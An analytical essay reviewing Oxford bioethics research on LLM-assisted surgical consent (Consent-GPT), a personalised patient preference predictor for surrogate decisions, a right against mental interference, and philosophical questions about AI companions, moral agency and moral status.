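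Junior doctors are a low standard of comparison, though, and their poor preparation is an equally good reason to train them better. A harder problem is that the app would refer worries it can't resolve to the surgeon, so it would have to detect when a worry remains unresolved. In the team's sample conversation, Jane tells the app that the operation sounds invasive but that she doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps a doctor or counsellor. This is decent advice, but a junior doctor who heard the same thing could stop and fetch the surgeon.

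Allen and colleagues also discussed invented facts and the habit of clicking through forms without reading them. They suggested testing the system's medical accuracy before use, adding questions that check whether the patient is paying attention, and making developers share liability for faults.

Small trials have since given the idea some support. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of AI in consent, including five in which an AI system took part in obtaining it. In a 2023 trial, heart patients who could question GPT-3 understood the risks of an angiogram better than those who had only a physician's explanation, and were about as satisfied. In a 2024 trial, men who used GPT-4 before a vasectomy appointment needed an average of 7.7 minutes with the doctor, compared with 10.6 for the others, and doctors judged that they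 understood the procedure better. Participants knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected the results. In another 2024 study, GPT-4 fabricated 37% of the references it gave when answering questions about orthopaedic surgery.

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) then surveyed British adults on 23 November 2024 and analysed 376 responses. Participants all read the same conversation, written by GPT-4, in which someone explained gallbladder surgery to a patient. One group was told that the surgeon had held the conversation, another that a junior doctor had, and another that Consent-GPT had. In every version the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating. Participants imagined that a known complication occurred, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the patient would be justified in suing the hospital.

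| Judgment | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consent was valid | 97.6% agreed | 96.2% agreed | 87.6% agreed |
| I would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% agreed | 93.1% agreed | 59.5% agreed |
| Suing is justified, though the patient had a warning | median 10 | median 10 | median 20 |
| Suing is justified, as the patient had no warning | median 75 | median 71 | median 81 |

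The hospital's legal risk seems to depend far more on whether the patient hears about a complication than on who mentions it. The findings on satisfaction are more of a problem for the proposal. Although most people accepted that a patient who had talked only to the app had given permission, more than a third would have been dissatisfied in that patient's place.

The wording was identical, so people who approved of the surgeon's explanation were approving of text written by GPT-4. But the doctors spoke to the patient in person for ten minutes on the morning of surgery, whereas the app was available online for two weeks. The extra time should have favoured the app, yet it was rated lower. People may have disliked the AI or missed meeting someone face to face, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

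### Can an LLM support a patient's autonomy?

In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) made a more ambitious case for such systems. They pointed out that people buying a house consult websites, relatives and lawyers rather than relying on one conversation with an estate agent, and that the decision is still their own. Wilkinson and Neil Levy call this kind of help scaffolding, and they think having it is part of what autonomy is.

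On this view, an LLM should do more than list risks. The physician would first discuss the patient's goals and broad values. The patient would then talk to the LLM over an extended period, and it would help her make vague values precise. A patient who says she values independence, for example, may not have considered whether a long rehabilitation threatens it more than a permanent disability would. The LLM would then write a report of her questions and any signs of confusion or pressure, which the physician would use to decide what still needed discussion before confirming consent.

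The LLM's questions could also steer the patient. Their order might suggest how many months of life she ought to trade for comfort, and she might defer to the LLM because computers seem objective. Allen and colleagues replied that doctors steer patients too, and that a hospital can audit an LLM's wording more easily than a surgeon's. They compared the fear that people will lose the skill of making decisions to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin memory.

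An audit would need to distinguish help from steering, which is difficult. If patients who use the LLM choose differently from those who don't, the LLM might have manipulated them or helped them understand their options better. Allen and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether choices fit the values patients expressed earlier, stay stable over time, and come with reasons patients can give in their own words. These checks would detect crude pressure, but they are less able to detect an LLM that changes patients' values, since a thoroughly persuaded patient would make a stable choice and explain it well. A patient's choice may also stop fitting her earlier values because she has thought harder about it.

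### The personalised patient preference predictor

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman who can no longer talk. Her heart stops, the lack of oxygen severely injures her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

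In many countries the people deciding for S, called surrogates, should try to choose as she would have chosen. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler, who later joined the team behind the personalised predictor, proposed using statistics to help them. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record their age, gender, religion, education and other characteristics. A model would then estimate what someone like the patient would want. Critics objected that this treats her as a sample of her demographic group, when her own reasons might be quite different.

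To build the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, developers would further train an existing LLM on a patient's own emails, blog posts and medical records, and on any answers she had given to questions about future treatment. They could add what relatives remember, or start from a model already trained on population surveys. They could also give a medical questionnaire more influence than her shopping history by repeating it more often during training.

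The P4 would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, including how much to involve her family, and how certain she would be. Relatives and doctors would consult it, and whoever has legal authority would still make the decision. Ideally she would have agreed to all this in advance and chosen which records to include.

Suppose that 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding, so the population model predicts that she would too. The P4 instead estimates a 70% chance that she would want it, and cites an email in which she supported her aunt's decision to keep an uncle alive after a stroke. Her husband and parents can now discuss the email. She may have been being kind to her aunt, or the uncle may have been conscious. Discussing this would be more useful than arguing about who knew her best. But there would still be a 30% chance that feeding her is against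 her wishes, and the P4 can't determine which mistake would be worse.

### How accurate would it be?

Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 of this design by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The closest was a 2025 prototype by Starke, Jox and colleagues, which used other machine-learning methods and achieved an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the P4 as technically too optimistic.

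The prototype's makers reported that it matched or beat typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. But the original proposal described surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Both could be true if relatives do well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. If so, researchers need to test a P4 on hard cases like S's, because an overall average is weak evidence of how well it does on them.

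Earp and colleagues also cited a study by Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers, who built LLM simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues wrote that 85% accuracy would be much better than that of most surrogates, but the figure is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets 68% right.

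The philosopher Ben Schwan raised another difficulty, which is whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues chose the latter, because a patient's terror of needles shouldn't rule out an intravenous drug she would otherwise want. This is sensible, but the available tests compare predictions with the choices that healthy people say they would make, so a model would score lower for correctly disregarding someone's fear of needles.

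### Objections to the P4

Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues answered that this sets a higher standard for software than for people. Doctors wouldn't ignore a brother's accurate report that S wanted tube feeding just because he never learned why. That seems right when S told him herself. But a P4 would often infer a wish she never expressed, and the reasons for it then matter more because they are all anyone can check.

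Starke and Jox also worried that the model could default to the most common opinion in its original training data. It would then be predicting from the views of the population, and it would mislead the patient's family, who would think its answers were based on her records. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical fault that testing could detect and better training could fix.

Several critics doubted that social media posts reveal what people really value, and others objected to software reading private messages. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude any source, and would run the model on local computers so the data need not leave them. Mertes asked why anyone should build such a model when patients could write down their wishes in an advance directive. Earp and colleagues replied that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to do so, and that a recent review found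 no evidence that such planning improves care at the end of life.

Mertes's objection still has some force. The P4 should work best for people who have answered detailed questions about treatment, but they have nearly written a directive already. For everyone else, it has to rely on emails about other things. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, from 2026, has a similarly blunt title and proposes a different AI predictor.

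In 2025 Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argued for keeping human surrogates. They said that people close to a patient can sometimes understand her values in ways a predictor can't, and that a doctor who relied on the P4 and left them out would be more inclined to impose decisions. They wanted the conversation to include relatives, friends and support workers. Earp and colleagues largely agreed. They wanted the P4 to supplement surrogates, who would remain responsible for the decision, and said families could normally decline to use it. But they added that knowing a patient intimately often doesn't lead to accurate predictions. They also suggested that having to explain a disagreement with the P4 might show that a relative is following their own wishes or worrying about money.

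This addresses the fear that software will replace the family better than the fear that it will intimidate them. Other critics pointed out that a number looks authoritative and that relatives may feel they have to disprove it. S's husband would need some confidence to tell a doctor that a 70% estimate is wrong because he remembers how S talked. Relatives can easily decline to consult the P4 beforehand, but disregarding its estimate is much harder once everyone has seen it.

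The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists a 2026 paper in *Neuroethics* by Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp on whether preference prediction is the future of decision-making for children. Extending the idea to children strains the original argument, which relied on respect for choices that patients could once make for themselves. A sixteen-year-old may have some settled views and years of messages, but a four-year-old has never been able to weigh up surgery. A predictor would have to guess what she might want as an adult, or else predict from her current likes and fears, which her parents may have good reason to overrule.

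### When an opaque system may enter healthcare

Nobody can fully inspect how an LLM arrives at an answer. In 2022 Savulescu preferred medical AI that people can interpret, but Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu observed in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2025) that interpretation may be impossible with LLMs. They proposed a decision procedure for judging a system by the risk of introducing it into care, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

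Consent-GPT and the P4 would probably fare differently under such a test. Experts can compare Consent-GPT's explanations with medical guidelines, a surgeon can read the transcript, and researchers can quiz patients on what they learned. An error may still do harm, but someone has a fair chance of finding it. S's relatives, however, will never learn whether the P4 was right about her. Researchers can estimate the P4's risk only from other people's answers to hypothetical questions, so the procedure has the least evidence to draw on where the stakes are highest.

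It could also miss harms that nobody thought to measure, such as a skewed sex ratio from embryo-ranking software. Risk can change after approval, when a developer updates the model or busy surgeons stop reading the transcripts.

Other philosophers would object to the P4 even if its estimates were perfect. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argued that a doctor who cannot explain a decision gives less respectful care, however reliable the AI is. Chan would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or where the doctor can independently confirm the result. Psychiatrists already prescribe lithium without knowing why it works, which is an obvious objection to Chan's argument. But they know from trials that lithium helps, and they can see whether a particular patient improves. No trial has yet shown that the P4 helps, and doctors cannot yet see whether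 it has helped a particular patient.

*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (2024) argues that patients should decide whether doctors use such systems on them, because even an accurate system would otherwise replace a paternalistic doctor with a paternalistic machine. Jane could make that choice by asking for a human being. S would have had to make it while she was healthy, and most healthy people probably wouldn't, since most don't write an advance directive.

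## Influence on minds, relationships with AI and the standing of AI systems

Thomas Douglas, now the Institute's interim director, held a European Research Council grant from 2020 to 2025 to study which ways of changing another person's mind are wrong, including some that leave the person better off. For example, a patient who talks to an LLM for weeks before an operation may end up wanting something different, and it is hard to say when that influence would wrong her. Other researchers in Oxford and Singapore have written about AI systems that people treat as companions or as copies of themselves, and about whether an AI system could be responsible for anything or have interests of its own.

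### The right against mental interference

Most people would agree that a doctor who vaccinates someone without her consent wrongs her by interfering with her body. Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) defends a similar right against interference with the mind. In one of its two arguments, Douglas considers cases in which changing someone's mind seems wrong and asks what best explains this. The other argument is that if people own themselves, they own their minds, and so have a right that others not interfere with them.

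According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through a process that is insensitive to reasons for or against the change. Suppose a woman believes it will rain because a friend told her the forecast. The friend has influenced her mind but not interfered with it, because she can consider whether the friend is reliable and whether the sky looks dark. A scientist who produced the same belief by electrically stimulating the brain circuits behind it would be interfering with her mind, because she would hold the belief whatever the weather.

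In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), Douglas described the right as a duty owed to the person that other considerations may outweigh. People can also waive the right by consenting.

A mental right could add protection to the bodily one, even though nobody can change a mind without changing a brain. A tiny change to the brain might be too slight to count as bodily interference and still transform somebody's mental life. Douglas compared the two rights to the rights over a book. Burning someone's copy violates her property right in the object, and plagiarising the text violates the copyright, although the text and the paper are in some sense the same thing.

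### Lucien's gloom

The 2024 article's argument is based on a single story. Lucien has been gloomy for a while and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and stimulates the mood centres of his brain for a few minutes. Lucien feels much better for a week and has no side effects, and the housemate knew in advance that there would be none.

Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien. The fact that Lucien had no chance to refuse doesn't fully explain why, because people constantly affect each other without asking. Someone might compliment a stranger's clothes, for example, and the stranger has no right to refuse the compliment. So some deeper right must explain why Lucien was entitled to refuse the electrodes. Douglas changed the story several times to rule out candidates for that right.

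| Version | What changes | Explanation it is meant to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour fixes Lucien's mood, so he could not have altered it himself | The housemate reduces his control over himself |
| Spiked coffee | A barista has been drugging him, so his gloom is already someone else's doing | The housemate makes him less independent of other people's interference |
| Dream modulation | The drug makes him gloomy only in wordless dreams about clouds, which he never remembers | The housemate interferes with his rational or autonomous thought |
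| Mentally inert stimulation | The current alters his brain to a similar extent but has no effect on his mind | The housemate wrongs him only by interfering with his body |

Douglas compares the last version with the dream. Both involve electrodes and similar changes to the brain, but he finds the stimulation more intrusive when it alters what Lucien experiences. If so, the bodily right can't account for the whole wrong, and a right over the mind would explain the rest.

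Critics might say that the housemate's real offence is controlling Lucien's mind, or influencing him in a way he can't avoid. Douglas replied with more variations in which the stimulation still seems wrong. It might be so unreliable that the housemate could hardly be said to control anything, or Lucien might have known about the plan and not bothered to lock his door.

Much of the argument depends on the dream case, where Douglas claims only that the wrong is at least mild. Some readers will feel that the offence is entering a man's bedroom with electrodes, and that the dreams hardly matter. The comparison with inert stimulation is meant to persuade them, but in real life anyone who alters a sleeping man's mood is taking a risk with his mind, and readers may keep reacting to that risk even after Douglas tells them to assume there is none.

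Some philosophers believe that the mind extends into the diaries and phones people think with. On that view, tearing a page out of a diary could be mental interference. Douglas was prepared to accept this implication, but offered anyone who found it absurd a narrower right that covers only the parts of the mind inside the body.

### Manipulation and coercion

Philosophers have usually discussed influence in terms of persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Coercion generally works through reasons. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint is responding sensibly to a threat, and the robber need not bypass his judgment to wrong him. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction*, which describes Douglas's research programme, therefore groups coercion with persuasion and incentives, and contrasts them with influence that bypasses a person's capacity to respond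 to reasons. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. In 2024 Douglas listed threats among the cases where intuition doesn't settle whether there is mental interference.

Manipulation overlaps much more with mental interference. Douglas kept the two apart partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and partly because he doubted that it is one kind of thing. On Robert Noggle's influential account, manipulating someone means causing her to have a mental state that is false, irrational or otherwise faulty. If a devious neuroscientist used brain stimulation to give someone a true and sensible belief, that might not be manipulation on Noggle's account, but it would plainly interfere with her mind.

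The distinction makes some complaints easier to state. Lucien doesn't have to show that the housemate made him irrational or that he would have been better off gloomy.

### Loot boxes, newsfeeds and advertisements

In 2024 Douglas used a deliberately narrow definition that covered only influence by purely physical means, such as drugs and electric currents. He thought it was too narrow, and gave another version of the story to show why. The housemate plays a buzzing sound while Lucien sleeps. Lucien once heard a similar buzz from a lamp when he received good news, and the association makes his dream happier. Association is a mental process, so the definition doesn't cover this case, yet the housemate seems to have done much the same thing as before.

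The book's definition can cover the buzzing sound, because the association would work whether or not Lucien had anything to be cheerful about. It also covers some commercial techniques. In *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post announcing *Protecting Minds*, Douglas described a game designer who uses loot boxes to boost a player's desire to continue, and a video platform that uses subliminal images to create pleasant associations with a product. He wrote that both "likely fall within this scope". A loot box is a bundle of virtual prizes whose contents players discover only when they open it. Loot boxes qualify because the rewards condition the player to want to keep playing without showing her that the game deserves more of her time.

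Douglas went a little further in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post for a blog that asks writers to discuss page 99 of their books. He wrote that covert drugging wrongs people, and so do some of the more familiar influences they repeatedly encounter online. The description of his programme lists bottomless newsfeeds among the techniques that bypass reasons. But bypassing reasons meets only one of the book's two conditions. To meet the other, a newsfeed would have to change someone's mental states significantly.

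Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, placed targeted advertising in the grey area between subliminal advertising, which seems wrong, and accurate, balanced information about a product, which seems fine. They used advertisements that AI aims at particular people to ask when influence becomes worrying and whether AI makes worrying influence more likely. Douglas has also considered what people may do to protect themselves. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's record of the project for 2021–22, the team defended using adblockers in some circumstances.

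How wrong an interference is may depend on how important the altered mental state was. Douglas suggested that a state can be important because many other mental states depend on it, as with a belief that science is a reliable guide to the truth, or because the person cares about it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. He was unsure whether indirect effects make the original wrong any greater, as when someone slips a mood-lifting drug into a man's coffee and the man later develops a passion for model trains. The same uncertainty would arise for a game or a newsfeed, because a small change in what someone wants to do each evening can gradually alter much else.

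### Does the right forbid too much?

According to the project's own report, the most important objection is that ordinary influence that nearly everyone accepts, including some standard marketing, might violate the right. Douglas's example is a woman who wears perfume on a date. The perfume makes her companion feel attracted to her without giving him a reason to be, and the effect may not be trivial, but it would be odd to say that she has violated his rights.

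Hazem Zohny, Savulescu and two colleagues argued in 2023 against narrowing the right to cases of harm, because people often harm each other's minds in ways that nobody has a right to be protected from. For example, someone may be devastated when a person she loves sincerely tells her that she is a disappointment. Requiring harm would also excuse Lucien's housemate, who did him good.

Douglas instead relies on a threshold, so that trivial changes don't count. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) considers the complaint that such a threshold is vague and could be low enough to let in advertising, news and everyday conversation. It defends the threshold as a matter of human rights law, with several replies:

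- Law often uses open terms, such as "private life", and courts work out their meaning case by case.
- Human rights mainly bind states, so they don't usually govern what happens on a date.
- People at least implicitly consent to much everyday influence, for instance by reading the news or going to a crowded pub.
- A right can cover a great deal and still allow justified exceptions. Germany's right to develop one's personality extends to feeding pigeons in the park.

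These replies help Douglas less. The right he defends is a moral one that holds between individuals, so he can't use the point about states. Consent is more promising, since people on dates expect perfume. But if going on a date counts as consent to perfume, choosing to play a game with loot boxes might count as consent to the boxes. Douglas could answer that players agree to be entertained without understanding how the rewards will affect them. That seems right for a child, but less so for an adult who has read about loot boxes and buys them anyway.

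William Ratoff accepted a broader right in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024). He holds that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and that influencing their thinking is fully permissible only when it engages their rational faculties. This rules out advertisements that give no reasons, as well as nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options appear. Ratoff thinks this result matches ordinary moral intuitions, but the perfume example suggests that it doesn't always.

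Both accounts also need a definition of engaging someone's reason. A friend may do it by raising an eyebrow, without stating any argument. Neil Levy, who works at the Institute, has argued that nudging is a way of giving reasons. If Levy is correct, much of what Ratoff condemns is permissible, and some of Douglas's examples might need to be reconsidered.

Douglas and T. Mitchell argued in 2024 that rational persuasion, or influencing people by offering them reasons, sometimes has the same features that make manipulation or paternalism wrong, and that online settings encourage such cases. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, attributed more of the wrong to the setting. For example, someone looking online for a healthier diet finds reasons on both sides that she can't assess, so she follows whichever side she saw first. This would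 count as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, although she was hardly in a position to reason.

### Companions and copies

Chatbots raise a different problem when users start to treat them as people. Beatrice Marchegiani argued in 2025 that human-like chatbots undermine users' autonomy by encouraging false beliefs about what the chatbots are. For example, someone might choose to stay up late comforting a chatbot because she falsely believes it is lonely.

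Telling users that they are talking to software may not be enough, because people can know this and still feel that someone is there. But that feeling might not involve a false belief, just as people cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist. If so, Marchegiani's argument would apply only to users who are mistaken, and it would be useful to know how many are.

Users also confide in these systems. Christopher Register, Maryam Ali Khan, Giubilini, Earp and Savulescu examined privacy in relationships between people and AI in a 2025 paper. The usual advice to share less fits poorly with such relationships, because people become close partly by telling each other private things. A friend can try to keep a secret, but one told to a chatbot may reach the company that runs it. Even if the company could never read the conversation, it is unclear whether the user would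 have lost any privacy to the chatbot itself. The answer may depend on whether the chatbot has a mind that can know the secret.

A personalised LLM can also stand in for its user, as the P4 would for a single medical decision. In 2025 Iglesias, Earp, Voinea and colleagues considered much fuller copies of a person, which they called digital doppelgängers, as a possible alternative to medical life extension. They accepted that such a copy may not be the same person on the leading theories of personal identity, but argued that it could still provide some of what people hope to gain from a longer life, partly because a person's life is closely connected to her relationships with others.

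How much comfort this offers depends on why someone wants to live longer. A scientist who mainly wants her theory finished might settle for a copy that can finish it. A grandmother who wants to watch her grandchildren grow up gains nothing from one, because she won't be there to see them. The grandchildren may enjoy talking to the copy, but it carries a risk for her, since it could express opinions she never held and she could no longer correct it.

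### Agency, virtue and moral status

Whether a chatbot could know a secret, or a copy could enjoy a conversation, depends on what AI systems are. Philosophers distinguish moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for what one does, from moral status, which means having interests that count for one's own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but not moral agency, so an AI system might in principle have one without the other.

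Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are not moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. Véliz compared them to "moral zombies", imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experiences. Such a being could rank pain as a bad outcome and avoid causing it, but it would not understand what it is to hurt someone, because it has never felt anything, and nothing would matter to it. On this view, it can't act for moral reasons, and it makes no sense to hold it accountable.

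The argument is more persuasive about caring than about understanding. People born unable to feel physical pain can still grasp that it is wrong to injure others. Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering and can reason from those. On that view, an agent must have felt something bad, but not necessarily the particular harm it is causing. It is harder to explain why an agent couldn't gain knowledge of suffering from an enormous number of descriptions, although a system with only descriptions might have no reason to care.

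Mihaela Constantinescu, of the University of Bucharest, and Crisp asked in 2022 whether robots that run on AI could be virtuous. They used Aristotle's account of virtue, which requires someone to do the right thing with the right feelings and in the right way. A generous person, for example, gives to the right people, is glad to do it, and understands why it is worth doing. Constantinescu and Crisp concluded that AI systems can behave as a virtuous person would but can't be virtuous.

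Both arguments depend on feeling, but virtue is a much higher standard than agency. A selfish man is not virtuous but is still responsible for what he does. So Constantinescu and Crisp's argument, even if correct, doesn't show that a robot can't be a moral agent, whereas Véliz's would. Good behaviour may be enough for a care home choosing a robot, but a resident who wants a friend has more reason to mind that the robot's kindness involves no feeling.

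If Véliz is right that only sentient systems can be moral agents, people could also wrong any AI that they could properly blame, since most philosophers think that a being that can suffer has interests that count. Such an AI might well acquire moral status before moral agency, as babies do. It would be difficult to tell whether that had happened, and Véliz had already discussed how hard it is to tell whether an AI is sentient in a 2016 post for the Centre.

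The Institute takes part in CAVAA (Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture), a European project that aims to explain awareness in living things and to engineer it in machines. The Oxford team works on the ethics. Register joined the project in 2024, and Voinea, who came from the University of Bucharest, took over his role after he left. The project treats awareness largely as a way of coping with what an animal or robot can't directly perceive, such as an unexplored room or another person's intentions. Engineers can test whether a robot does this well, but a robot might pass and still feel nothing, so success would not by itself give it moral status or make it an agent in Véliz's sense.
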